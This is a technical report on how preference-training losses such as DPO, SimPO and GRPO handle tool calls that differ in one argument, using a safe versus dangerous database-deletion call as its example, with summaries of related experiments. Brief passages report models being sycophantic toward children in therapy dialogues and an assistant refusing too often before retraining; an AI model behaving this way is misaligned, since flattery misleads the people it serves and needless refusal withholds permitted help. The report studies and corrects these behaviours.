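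The original GRPO loss doesn't use equal factors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, distinguishes three conventions: dividing each response's terms by its own length, dividing all terms by the total number of tokens in the group, and not dividing at all. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that GRPO originally used the first and a later version, DAPO, uses the second. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the third and also drops the division by the standard deviation, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Dropping that division doesn't affect the cancellation on the prefix, which depends on subtracting the mean, because the standard deviation is the same for the whole group.

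Suppose the model writes four deletion calls. Three choose `staging` and earn a reward of 1, and one chooses `production` and earns 0. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.25 for each safe call and −0.75 for the dangerous one. If the safe calls have 29 tokens and the dangerous one has 30, dividing each by its own length leaves

$$\frac{3 \times 0.25}{29} - \frac{0.75}{30} \approx 0.0009$$

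on each prefix token, about a tenth of the upward push from one safe call. If the dangerous response had gone on for 300 tokens, the leftover would be 0.023, or 90% of the combined upward push from the three safe calls. Shorter failures reverse the sign and push the prefix down. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when GRPO trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters. That would push shared openings up, although those were long reasoning traces and not tool calls.

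*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on models that handle images, makes the general point that multiplying each response's advantage by its own coefficient stops the advantages from summing to zero. It addresses this by making the token weights in each response add up to the response's length. That preserves each response's total, but a shared token can still have different weights in different responses, so a shared prefix may not cancel.

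Equal factors also have a drawback. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that under DAPO's convention a longer response has more total influence, and because failures tend to be long, the pushes down outweigh the pushes up. It instead subtracts the average over all tokens in the group rather than the average over responses. This balances the total push, but when responses differ in length, their advantages generally no longer sum to zero. In the example with 29 and 30 tokens, the prefix would again have a leftover of about a tenth of one safe call's push. In a group with rewards of both 0 and 1, the total push and the push on a shared prefix can both balance only if the rewarded and unrewarded responses have the same average length.

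In a GRPO group, some text may also be shared by only some of the responses, which can't happen in a single DPO pair. Assuming DAPO's convention and one update per batch, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO in effect assigns a shared stretch of text the mean reward of the responses that contain it. If all six responses in a group call `delete_database`, the function name has the group's mean reward and an advantage of zero. If two of the six ask a question instead, the function name has a nonzero advantage whenever the average reward for calling differs from the average for asking. GRPO can therefore train the decision to call the tool, which is missing from a DPO pair whose calls differ only in the environment argument.

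This can go wrong when a good call shares its opening with bad ones. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six responses begin with the same three tokens and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening has an advantage of −0.22, so GRPO makes it less likely even though the best response starts with it. This effect is three times as strong because three responses contain the opening. Overlaps are common, at least in mathematical reasoning, where only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had none. Dividing each token's term by the number of responses that share it raised scores in 15 of 20 comparisons with standard GRPO. With that change, the terms for a prefix shared by the whole group still sum to zero.

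Three other features of GRPO can affect the prefix:

- **The penalty for drifting from the reference model.** Every response adds this term with the same sign, so it accumulates on the prefix and pulls drifted tokens back. DPO has no separate term of this kind.
- **Clipping.** When the software makes several updates on one batch, GRPO ignores an upward push on a token that has already risen past a limit, and a downward push on one that has fallen past it. Beyond either limit only one side of the cancellation remains, and it moves the token back.
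- **Mini-batches.** Software often splits the sampled responses at random and updates the model after each part. If three safe calls are in one part and the dangerous call is in the next, the first update pushes the prefix up and the second pushes it down from a different starting point.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, tested the last of these on math problems. Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same mini-batch raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 37.8 to 42.3, and those of two smaller models by 1.8 and 1.1 points. Putting the rewarded and unrewarded responses in separate mini-batches made training worse. They also found that a smaller share of the update goes to formatting and template words in GRPO than in training on successful responses alone. Most of those words came after the responses had diverged,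 which suggests that the gradients on shared text partly cancel even when the text before it differs. The higher scores could come from less noisy updates in general rather than from cancellation, and none of the tasks involved choosing a tool's arguments.

GRPO gets no gradient from a group in which every response earns the same reward. If a model writes `production` once in five thousand attempts, nearly every group of eight will contain only safe calls and so give no gradient, either in the prefix or at the argument.

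The table gives the direct push on a prefix that all the compared calls share, leaving out GRPO's drift penalty and clipping.

| Loss | Leftover weight on a prefix token | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO, IPO without averaging | 0 | none |
| CPO, SLiC-HF | $\lambda$ | up |
| DPO-Positive | $\lambda$ × pair weight if the chosen call has lost probability, otherwise 0 | up or none |
| KTO, first update | $\beta(\lambda_D - \lambda_U)/4$ | none if the coefficients are equal |
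| KTO, later updates | $\beta[\lambda_D s(\beta(g^+ - z_0)) - \lambda_U s(\beta(g^- - z_0))]$ | either |
| GAW-PO | $(1 - w_t)$ × DPO's weight | up |
| GRPO, same factor for every response | 0 | none |
| GRPO, each response divided by its own length | $\sum_i a_i / \lvert y_i \rvert$ | up if the penalized calls are longer, down if they are shorter |

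## How does length enter?

The length of the shared prefix doesn't affect the DPO loss, because the prefix cancels whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000. If two calls that differ in one argument have different lengths, the extra tokens come from that argument. These tokens add their own terms to the margin, and under losses that divide by length, they also stop the prefix from canceling. Length also matters at the end of the call, where the model learns when to stop.

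### Longer values under plain DPO

Every DPO pair starts with a margin of 0, however long its calls are. During training, each extra token in a value can add to the margin. The gain from a safe token is limited because its probability can't rise above 1, but a dangerous token's log-probability can fall without limit.

Suppose the safe value has one token and the dangerous value has four. After the first dangerous token, the model gives each of the other three a probability of 0.5, and a single alternative token takes the rest. If training adjusts the logits directly, the first step adds $2\kappa$ to the margin at the divergence point and $0.5\kappa$ at each later token. The contribution at each later token approaches $2\kappa$ per step as that token becomes less likely. Leaving the suffix aside, when the margin reaches 10, the divergence point has contributed only about 3.7. It would have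 contributed all 10 if the dangerous value had one token. The pair weight is 0.27 in both cases (with $\beta = 0.1$), so training slows equally, even though the model has learned far less in the four-token case about which value to start writing.

A long safe value causes less of this. Three later safe tokens that start at probability 0.5 can each gain at most 0.69 in log-probability, so at least 7.9 of a margin of 10 must come from the divergence point. But DPO also trains the model to write those later tokens. Suppose the safe query is `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE created < '2025-01-01'` and the dangerous query is `DELETE FROM sessions`. The choice that matters is between `WHERE` and the closing quotation mark, and DPO does compare those. It then also raises the probability of that particular column and date, and nothing in the dangerous query offsets the increase. These effects are small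 if the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, for example because it is copying a server name from the prompt.

Response length has visible effects on DPO in ordinary chat data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on subsets of one dataset that differed in response length, and got different training and test results. But those replies differed throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra tokens in one argument's value from that of everything else that makes a reply long.

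### Dividing by length

SimPO is the best-known preference loss that uses averages instead of sums. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and defined the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target for how far the chosen response should be ahead. Their reason for averaging was that longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities. If the chosen response is longer, a loss on the totals would force the model to inflate the probabilities of long text. When they removed the division, the model wrote longer and worse replies. With it, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality.

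When the calls in a near-identical pair differ in length, dividing by length stops the gradient on their shared prefix from cancelling. For example, suppose the calls share 20 prefix tokens and 8 suffix tokens, and the safe value has 4 tokens while the dangerous value has 1. The safe call then has 32 tokens and the dangerous call 29. Leaving out $\beta$ and the pair's sigmoid factor, which both calls share, each prefix token gets a weight of 1/32 from the safe call and −1/29 from the dangerous one. These weights sum to −0.0032 per token, or −0.065 over the whole prefix. By comparison, each token of the safe value has a weight of 0.031.

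SimPO therefore pushes the shared part of the call down, including the function name. If the dangerous value is longer, the sign flips:

| Tokens in safe value | Tokens in dangerous value | Weight on each prefix token | Total over 20 prefix tokens | Weight on each safe-value token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.0032 | −0.065 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.0011 | +0.023 | 0.034 |
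| 1 | 4 | +0.0032 | +0.065 | 0.034 |

In the third row, the tokenizer splits `production` in two and keeps `staging` whole. Under DPO the split has no effect on the prefix, but under SimPO it makes the model slightly more likely to call `delete_database`. Under SimPO, then, whether the model becomes more or less likely to make that call would depend partly on how the tokenizer splits environment names.

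A longer prefix doesn't make this much worse. When the safe value is longer, the total over the prefix equals the weight of one safe-value token, times the difference in length, times the prefix's share of the dangerous call. If the safe value is three tokens longer, the total can't exceed the weight of three safe-value tokens. The total is about two tokens' worth with a 20-token prefix and nearly three with a 500-token prefix.

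The weights also overstate the effect, because most prefix tokens are nearly certain and have tiny gradients. Suppose the model gives `delete_database` a probability of 0.6, with a single alternative. For the argument, it gives 0.3 to the first token of the safe value and 0.6 to the first token of the dangerous value. If training adjusts the logits directly, the first step lowers the function name's log-probability by 0.001 and raises the safe token's by 0.042, in units of the learning rate times $\beta$ times the sigmoid factor. The effect on the function name is about 40 times smaller, but it could still add up in a dataset where the safe values are nearly always longer, since nearly every pair would push the same way.

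Padding the values to equal length in tokens would restore the cancellation, but the signal would still be divided by the length of the call. This hardly matters for short calls. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, and for a 29-token call, 2 divided by the length is 0.069, not far below DPO's usual 0.1. If both responses begin with the same 480 tokens of reasoning, each has 509 tokens and the figure drops to 0.004, while DPO would still train the argument as strongly as before.

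The target $\gamma$ also becomes hard to reach. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the average log-probabilities have to differ by 0.5. That is a difference of 14.5 in total log-probability for a 29-token call, almost all of it from one argument, and about 250 for a 509-token response. The sigmoid factor therefore stays high long after the model has learned the choice, and SimPO keeps applying a weak gradient to a pair that DPO would have mostly stopped training on.

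Averaging log-probability over tokens can also rank two calls in the opposite order from their probabilities. Meng and colleagues argue that the average is closer to what guides generation, and they found that after DPO only about half of the training pairs had a higher average for the chosen response. But an agent chooses between `staging` and `production` by their probabilities at that point in the call. Suppose the model writes the 32-token safe call 44% of the time and the 29-token dangerous call 46% of the time. The average log-probabilities are −0.0257 and −0.0268, so the safe call ranks higher even though the model writes it less often.

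Averaging has a clearer benefit when the responses differ greatly in length. Yuan and colleagues explain that the longer response can then have a much larger gradient, and dividing by length keeps it from dominating. Two calls of 32 and 29 tokens have little imbalance to correct. When the safe call is longer, the division also slightly weakens the protection of the suffix, because it multiplies the cosine threshold from the suffix calculation by 29/32. The threshold for `true` after `confirm` falls from 0.1 to 0.09.

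RRHF and ORPO, two other losses in Meng and colleagues' comparison, also use average log-probabilities. RRHF adds a likelihood term for the chosen response, which would usually outweigh the small prefix gradient left over from unequal lengths. ORPO also rewards the chosen response directly, and it compares odds instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to the call with the higher average. ORPO's prefix gradients therefore don't cancel even when the lengths match.

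### IPO with averages

A developer can get length normalization without asking for it, for example by using the version of IPO that averages over tokens. Hugging Face described this averaging in older documentation for its trainer, but the current documentation doesn't mention it, so anyone using the option would need to check the installed code.

Besides bringing back the prefix, averaging changes what IPO's target means. With the parameter at the trainer's default of 0.1, the target is a margin of 5 for summed log-probabilities. Averaging over 29 tokens raises the target to a summed margin of 145. At a summed margin of 10, the push on the argument would still be 93% of its initial strength, so the target would do almost nothing to prevent overfitting. To get a summed target of 5 for 29-token calls, the developer would need to set the parameter to 2.9.

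Hugging Face also offers a length-normalized DPO called `sigmoid_norm`, which leaves the same fractions on the prefix as SimPO. With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, each argument token in a 29-token call has about 1/29 of the weight it would have under ordinary DPO.

### Learning when to stop

The end-of-turn token is the last token of the suffix that both calls share. DPO pushes its probability down in the dangerous call, which can also make the safe call less likely to end.

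Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, observed a drop of this kind when training models to play the therapist in Chinese-language sessions with autistic children. The models tended to be sycophantic, for example by agreeing when a child said something false or following the child off topic. To make preference pairs, the researchers had a model reply to a mistaken or evasive child. If the reply was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few edits as possible, and the original became the rejected response. If the reply was good, GPT-4.1 made a sycophantic version to reject. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

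They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and studied one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in more detail. DPO raised its share of non-sycophantic replies from 58% to 87%, as judged by GPT-4.1. But the replies also got longer and more repetitive:

| | Before preference training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 9.54 tokens | 17.76 tokens |
| Replies of 30 tokens or more | 2.20% | 10.44% |
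| Repeated four-token sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% |

In one reply, the DPO-trained model correctly rejected a child's claim that excavators have wings, then asked "What type of machine is it?" over and over. The problem also appeared on ordinary therapy dialogues outside the sycophancy test, where average length rose from 10.25 to 19.31 tokens.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues gave the models a complete reference reply and measured the probability that they would end the turn there. This probability was substantially lower after DPO. They then let each model continue for 16 more tokens, always taking the most likely token, and the DPO-trained model's probability of stopping remained lower throughout.

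These results fit the suffix calculation, but they don't isolate its effect. Although GPT-4.1 was told to make minimal edits, the two replies in a training pair were only 37% similar on average by edit distance, far less than two calls that differ in one argument. The chosen replies were also longer, at 16.26 characters against 12.78. DPO may have taught the model to prefer longer replies, particularly where the rejected reply stopped and the chosen one continued. When the researchers dropped the minimal-edit instruction, the length gap grew to about 7.6 characters and DPO's average output rose from 17.76 to 19.20 tokens. This is consistent with length playing a role, although the looser pairs also differed in other ways.

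Their own method, TD-DPO, changes token weights only in the rejected reply, halving the weight of tokens that the two replies share and doubling the weight of tokens that differ. After training, replies averaged 7.75 tokens with 0.33% repetition, and the probability of stopping stayed close to its original level. The halved weight makes the downward push on a shared end-of-turn token weaker than the upward push, which doubles the cosine threshold for a fall in the output-layer model. On an identical prefix, it would also leave a net upward push of half DPO's weight.

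SimPO also kept replies short in this study, at 7.94 tokens, but that isn't good evidence for length normalization. The researchers report using the same hyperparameters in all their experiments, with $\beta$ at 0.08, while Meng and colleagues recommend at least 2.0 for SimPO. For a 10-token reply, SimPO's weight per token would have been a tenth of DPO's. The model may have kept stopping early because SimPO trained it less strongly.

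Tool calls leave the model less room to add length. A model that makes one call at a time is nearly certain to end its turn after the last closing brace, and training barely changes the probability of a nearly certain token. Training can affect length more in agents that can make several calls in one turn. Suppose the model would stop with probability 0.9 after the staging call and 0.6 after the production call, where it might add a second call to check what it deleted. If the cosine between the internal states is 0.9, the output-layer formula gives a fall of 0.052 in the log-probability of stopping after the safe call, in the units used for the suffix. The model would become more likely to follow a correct deletion with another call, which is worth checking for after training.

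### Cutting both calls to the same length

Another remedy for unequal lengths is to truncate the longer response to the length of the shorter one, then train without changing the loss. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET) in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that early tokens matter most, because a bad start affects everything after it. When they had models complete the first part of chosen and rejected replies, the difference in quality appeared early and then leveled off.

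On AlpacaEval 2, POET raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO from 12.9% to 24.7%. Cutting each response to half its own length gave only 17.2%, so equal lengths helped more than shortening alone. In a safety test, POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues say this is because refusals and compliant responses usually differ from the first few words.

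POET favors beginnings, but it never cuts off the point where two complete calls diverge, even when they differ in a dangerous argument that comes late. Xiao and colleagues warn that POET may not work when the deciding token is near the end. However, complete calls both finish with an end-of-turn token, so the shorter one can't be just the beginning of the longer one, and they must differ within the shorter call's length.

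Cutting by a fixed percentage is riskier. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each chat response, and DPO worked about as well as it did on full responses. But keeping the first half of a 29-token deletion call leaves 14 tokens and cuts off the environment argument at position 21. The two calls would then be identical, so the pair would produce no gradient.

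POET cuts off the end of the longer tool call. If the safe call has 32 tokens and the dangerous call has 29, the safe call loses its last three, including the end-of-turn token. The dangerous call keeps its end-of-turn token, so DPO still pushes down the probability of ending the turn after the dangerous call but no longer pushes it up after the safe one. With the stopping probabilities above, the fall in the safe call grows from 0.052 to 0.072. If the dangerous value is longer, POET removes the end of that call instead, and stopping becomes more likely after the safe call. POET's effect on length also varies in chat, where it made the Mistral model's replies shorter with DPO and longer with SimPO.

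POET can also remove the safe argument if the responses include different reasoning. Suppose the safe response reasons for 400 tokens before its call, while the dangerous one reasons for 100 and then makes a 29-token call. POET cuts the safe response at 129 tokens, partway through its reasoning. Training on the pair then pushes down the probability of `production`, but the truncated safe response no longer contains the call with `staging`.

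For pairs that share a prefix, POET restores the cancellation in SimPO by truncating both calls to 29 tokens. Developers can get the same truncation in Hugging Face's trainer by setting `ld_alpha` to 0, which masks tokens past the shorter response's length. Values between 0 and 1 reduce those tokens' weight instead. The option, which comes from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), preserves the cancellation at any setting because both copies of a prefix token are at the same position and get the same weight.

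Xiao and colleagues compared POET with D²PO and SamPO. D²PO also weights tokens by position, so a shared prefix cancels, but each token counts less than the one before it. With the recommended factor of 0.98, an argument at position 21 keeps about two thirds of its weight, while one after 500 tokens of reasoning keeps less than a ten-thousandth. SamPO computes the loss on a random subset of tokens. If the software draws that subset separately for each call, it can keep `delete_database` in one call and drop it from the other, which leaves a gradient on the function name that would cancel under DPO.

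## What do experiments on near-identical structured outputs show?

The closest published experiments are by Fodeh and colleagues, who compared their method, TAB-PO, with DPO and five of its variants on edited JSON records. A wrong label in a JSON record resembles a wrong argument in a tool call, because the two outputs in a pair have identical text before it and often after it. However, the records aren't tool calls and nothing in them is dangerous.

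### Pairs of JSON records

In the first task, PV-Miner, the model reads a message between a patient and a clinician and writes a list of records. Each record has a broad code, a narrower sub-code and the words that justify them. When a doctor writes "No worries! Thank you for letting me know. Best wishes," the correct output has three records, with sub-codes for connection, gratitude and signing off. In the second task, SciERC, the model reads scientific text and lists its entities, the relations between them and the mentions that refer to the same thing.

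For a label edit, the researchers picked a record whose label the fine-tuned model often got wrong and replaced the correct label with one the model tended to write instead. A second kind of edit changed a link between records, for example by reversing the statement that the program GraphParser is used for parsing. The other two kinds deleted a correct record or added an unsupported one.

These pairs are messier than the two deletion calls. In the researchers' PV-Miner example of a label edit, two labels change in the same output. An edit that deletes a record is more like leaving out a whole tool call than getting an argument wrong. Some outputs are also long, up to 1,140 tokens in PV-Miner and 3,112 in SciERC, so a wrong label near the start can have thousands of tokens after it.

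Tokens that carry a scored decision make up 20.0% of the output in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. These shares count every label, quotation and link, whether or not it differs between the two outputs in a pair, so they don't measure how much the outputs differ. By the same definition, `delete_database`, `staging` and `true` would all carry decisions in the safe call, although only `staging` differs from the dangerous call.

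### A supervised term for uncertain tokens

TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that directly rewards uncertain tokens in the chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t:\,p_t<\tau} -\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's current probability for the $t$-th token of the chosen output, $\tau$ is a threshold and $n$ is the number of tokens with probabilities below $\tau$. If every token's probability is above the threshold, the term is zero. The researchers' ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, used $\tau = 0.87$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$ as standard settings.

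Suppose that in the safe deletion call the model gives the argument name `environment` a probability of 0.6, `staging` 0.3 and every other token more than 0.87. Only these two tokens are below the 0.87 threshold, so the added term gives each a weight of 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's own weight also starts at 0.25. The upward push on `staging` therefore doubles, and `environment` also gets an upward push, which would cancel under DPO alone. Once `staging` passes 0.87, `environment` gets the whole added weight of 0.5.

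As with other likelihood terms, `delete_database` would get the same push if the model were unsure of it.

### TAB-PO against DPO

Fodeh and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three random seeds per configuration. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the change in F1 from the fine-tuned model, averaged over the six models.

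| Method | PV-Miner codes | PV-Miner sub-codes | SciERC relations | SciERC coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TI-DPO | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DPO raised relation F1 by 0.51, from 50.55 to 51.06, while TAB-PO raised it by 6.08. Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat the best other method in 39 of 42 comparisons. Plain DPO lowered the PV-Miner code score for four of the six models, so training on near-identical pairs with DPO alone didn't reliably help.

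TI-DPO, which weights tokens by their estimated importance, did about as poorly as DPO. DPO-Positive adds its extra term only when the chosen output as a whole has lost probability, whereas TAB-PO's term acts on individual tokens, including ones the model was uncertain about before preference training. TAB-PO's much larger gains suggest that correcting those weak tokens matters, in addition to preventing new losses.

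IPO did far worse than DPO on PV-Miner, where the code score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.10 to 12.75. On SciERC, IPO did about as well as DPO. Both losses cancel the shared prefix if they sum log-probabilities, so cancellation alone doesn't determine how well a model learns from these pairs.

### What produced the gains?

Fodeh and colleagues ran their ablations on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the added term covered only very unlikely tokens, reduced F1 by 18.3 points on average on PV-Miner and 4.3 on SciERC. They conclude that the term has to cover the right tokens and be strong enough.

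With the lower threshold, the model scored 61.58 on codes and 48.58 on sub-codes. The same model scored 74.80 and 70.68 with plain DPO, which has no added term. The loss of the added term's benefit therefore can't be the whole explanation, because that should have lowered the scores only to about DPO's level.

One possible cause, which the researchers didn't test, is the averaging in the added term. When fewer tokens are below the threshold, each gets a larger weight, and if only one is below it, that token gets the full 0.5, twice DPO's starting weight. Weakening the term by cutting $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1, without changing the threshold, did much less damage, reducing F1 by 0.9 points on PV-Miner and 1.1 on SciERC.

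The experiments also don't show how much the rejected outputs contribute, because Fodeh and colleagues didn't run the added term without the DPO loss. That term uses only the chosen output, so it amounts to extra supervised training on tokens that are difficult for the model. Some of their results are consistent with the term producing much of the improvement. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 improved all three PV-Miner scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points, while moderate changes to $\beta$ had little effect.

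Training with three rejected outputs for each input raised PV-Miner scores by 3.1 points on average and SciERC scores by 0.6. The additional contrasts may have caused these gains. But if each rejected output forms its own pair, the model also trains on the correct output three times as often, which would strengthen the supervised part of training.

The kind of edit mattered surprisingly little. On PV-Miner, deleting records instead of changing labels (the standard setup) changed the three scores by +0.3, −0.3 and +1.2, and adding records changed them by −0.5, −0.2 and −0.7. On SciERC, the alternative edits lowered relation F1 by at most 1.8 points. If TAB-PO's gains came mainly from comparing a right and a wrong label in the same position, pairs with whole records missing should have worked much worse.

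The source of the wrong labels made a small difference. Using mistakes chosen by experts instead of ones sampled from the model's own confusions lowered F1 by 0.8 points on PV-Miner and 1.3 on SciERC. This modestly supports choosing a rejected argument that the model might actually write.

### Token weights and gradient shares

In a separate test, the researchers added token weights to TAB-PO, giving more weight to labels, quoted text and links than to punctuation and field names. The gains were small:

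| Measure | TAB-PO | With token weights |
|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner codes | 80.49 | 80.86 |
| PV-Miner sub-codes | 78.08 | 79.58 |
| PV-Miner text spans | 85.29 | 85.69 |
| SciERC entities | 91.04 | 91.44 |
| SciERC relations | 46.67 | 47.09 |
| SciERC text spans | 84.98 | 85.12 |
| SciERC coreference | 35.11 | 35.81 |

Both copies of a shared prefix token have the same weight, so the weights can change the preference term only from the first token that differs onward. Because the researchers added the weights to a method that already protects uncertain tokens, their results don't show how much the weights would improve plain DPO.

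Fodeh and colleagues also tracked how the gradient was distributed across tokens during training. They sorted tokens into those that carry decisions, JSON punctuation, and other formatting such as field names. A larger share of the gradient fell on decision tokens with TAB-PO than with DPO and its variants. TAB-PO's added term acted mostly on decision tokens, especially early in training, and to a lesser extent on punctuation.

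Part of this shift follows from the method's design. If the most uncertain tokens are mostly labels and links, adding gradient on uncertain tokens raises their share of the total, even if the gradient on every brace stays the same. A smaller share for braces therefore doesn't prove that DPO's gradient on them was harmful, or that TAB-PO removed it.

The categories also don't separate the shared prefix, the argument and the shared suffix. A correct label before the divergence point, the wrong label at that point and an identical label after it all count as decisions, although only the first cancels under DPO. The measurements support the claim that DPO doesn't focus on decision tokens in these tasks, but they can't show how much of the remaining gradient comes from the suffix.

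The most useful result for tool calls is that correcting uncertain tokens in the chosen output can help a lot when DPO alone helps little. Fodeh and colleagues mention tool calling only as future work, noting that two tool calls could also differ in a single argument.

### Training on wrong tool arguments

Several projects since 2025 have trained tool-using models on preference pairs, but none of those discussed here isolates the effect of one wrong or unsafe argument. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) describes a broader gap in earlier research, which treats a correct call as a single unit and hasn't studied how models generate its parameters as a separate problem. Software can force a model to produce a call in a valid format, but this doesn't stop the model from choosing `production` when it should choose `staging`, because both are valid values.

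The pair in which Pötzsch and colleagues contrast `"usd"` with `"USD"` differs in a single argument, like the pairs this report covers. But their training data mixes such pairs with wrong function names, missing arguments and responses that contain no call. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an equal mix of DPO and supervised loss, using up to 50,000 pairs in each of four runs. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on data from *ToolRM* (2025), a project that trains reward models to give each tool call a single score.

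They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-use benchmark. On its "live" questions, which people contributed, accuracy rose from 76.54% to 77.55% with the researchers' own data and fell to 75.20% with the ToolRM data. On the "non-live" calls, accuracy fell from 87.04% to 86.81% with their own data. Both datasets contain many kinds of error, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the argument errors.

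The supervised half of the loss also pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen call, including the shared prefix. Pötzsch and colleagues found that their data favored making calls over abstaining, and they attribute this to the lack of examples in which no tool is suitable. Training the model to produce the opening of every chosen call would have a similar effect. Their dataset could still support a cleaner test, because it includes a score for how closely each rejected call matches the correct one. A researcher could use the scores to find near matches and keep only those with one wrong argument.

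Ross and colleagues included wrong argument values, missing arguments and omitted calls in the tool-call half of their preference data. After reward-aware preference optimization, their 8-billion-parameter model was still about 62% accurate on ordinary BFCL calls, whereas supervised training on their data about when to call tools lowered its accuracy to 57.5%.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.0% with preference training and to 51.7% with supervised training. Preference training preserved ordinary calls better for both models, but the two approaches used different data and different losses. The researchers didn't train separately on the pairs with wrong values, so it isn't clear whether those pairs caused the difference.

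### Pairs from the point where two runs diverge

Other projects compare whole actions by an agent. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, looked for the turn where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task first took different actions. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen response and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected one, with the shared history in the prompt. The data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank.

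This divergence point is a turn in a conversation, not a token. The two actions may call different functions, or one may be a message to the customer. One of Tang's two methods for finding pairs discards any whose actions score above 0.80 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The two deletion calls score above 0.9, so this method would discard them. The other method requires only that the actions differ, so it could keep a pair with one wrong argument.

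Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 161 pairs with ordinary DPO. A separate planning system had raised the model's average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO raised it to 0.355. In the retail tasks, the share of runs in which every action was correct rose from 41% to 46%. Missing arguments, the one error category that directly concerns arguments, didn't improve overall. They rose from 2% to 6% of airline runs and from 24.4% to 25.8% of banking runs.

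The training logs give a reason to be careful when interpreting margins. Shown here are three of the 16 configurations Tang tried. The chosen response's reward is positive if the trained model makes that response more likely than the reference model does.

| Result | Chosen response's reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | +0.03 | 2.83 |
| Overfitted agent | −0.28 | 3.93 |
| Agent that forgot earlier skills | −1.16 | 5.05 |

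The worst agent had the largest margin. This is likelihood displacement in a tool-using model. Tang found the chosen response's reward more useful than the margin for picking a checkpoint. The two worse agents also trained for longer, and the worst had a higher learning rate, so the fall in the chosen response's probability may have resulted from too much training rather than caused the failures.

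*Davinci-Tool* compares assistant turns in a similar way. Its developers let each of two alternative turns play out and preferred the one with the better outcome. They left later turns out of the DPO loss so that text after the decision couldn't add gradients. But the two turns themselves could differ in more than just an argument.

### Training agents to act safely

The agent-safety experiments involve dangers more like the one in the deletion example, but their preference pairs are much less like the pair in that example. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks, the risk is that the agent will call a tool with a wrong argument. For example, one user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without saying how much, and the agent should check the records before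 entering a number.

Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and paired attempts whose safety scores differed by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 3. After DPO on these pairs, four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters became much safer on tasks they hadn't trained on. When Plaut then trained them to be more helpful, 84% of the safety gain remained.

But the chosen and rejected attempts came from different models, so they could differ in wording, choice of tools and number of steps. The pairs therefore can't separate skill in choosing an argument, such as a dose, from caution about acting. An agent could become safer just by asking more questions. This is a real concern because safer models tended to be less helpful across all of Plaut's training setups.

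*ToolRLA* (2026) used 2,038 DPO pairs to train the wording of replies, teaching an assistant to discuss investment yields and market forecasts without breaking compliance rules. At first, the model refused too often, in 8% of cases. Adding about 300 pairs that preferred a helpful answer to an overcautious one, and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, reduced this to 1.5%. Excessive refusal could also appear if safe tool calls in a dataset are mostly refusals.

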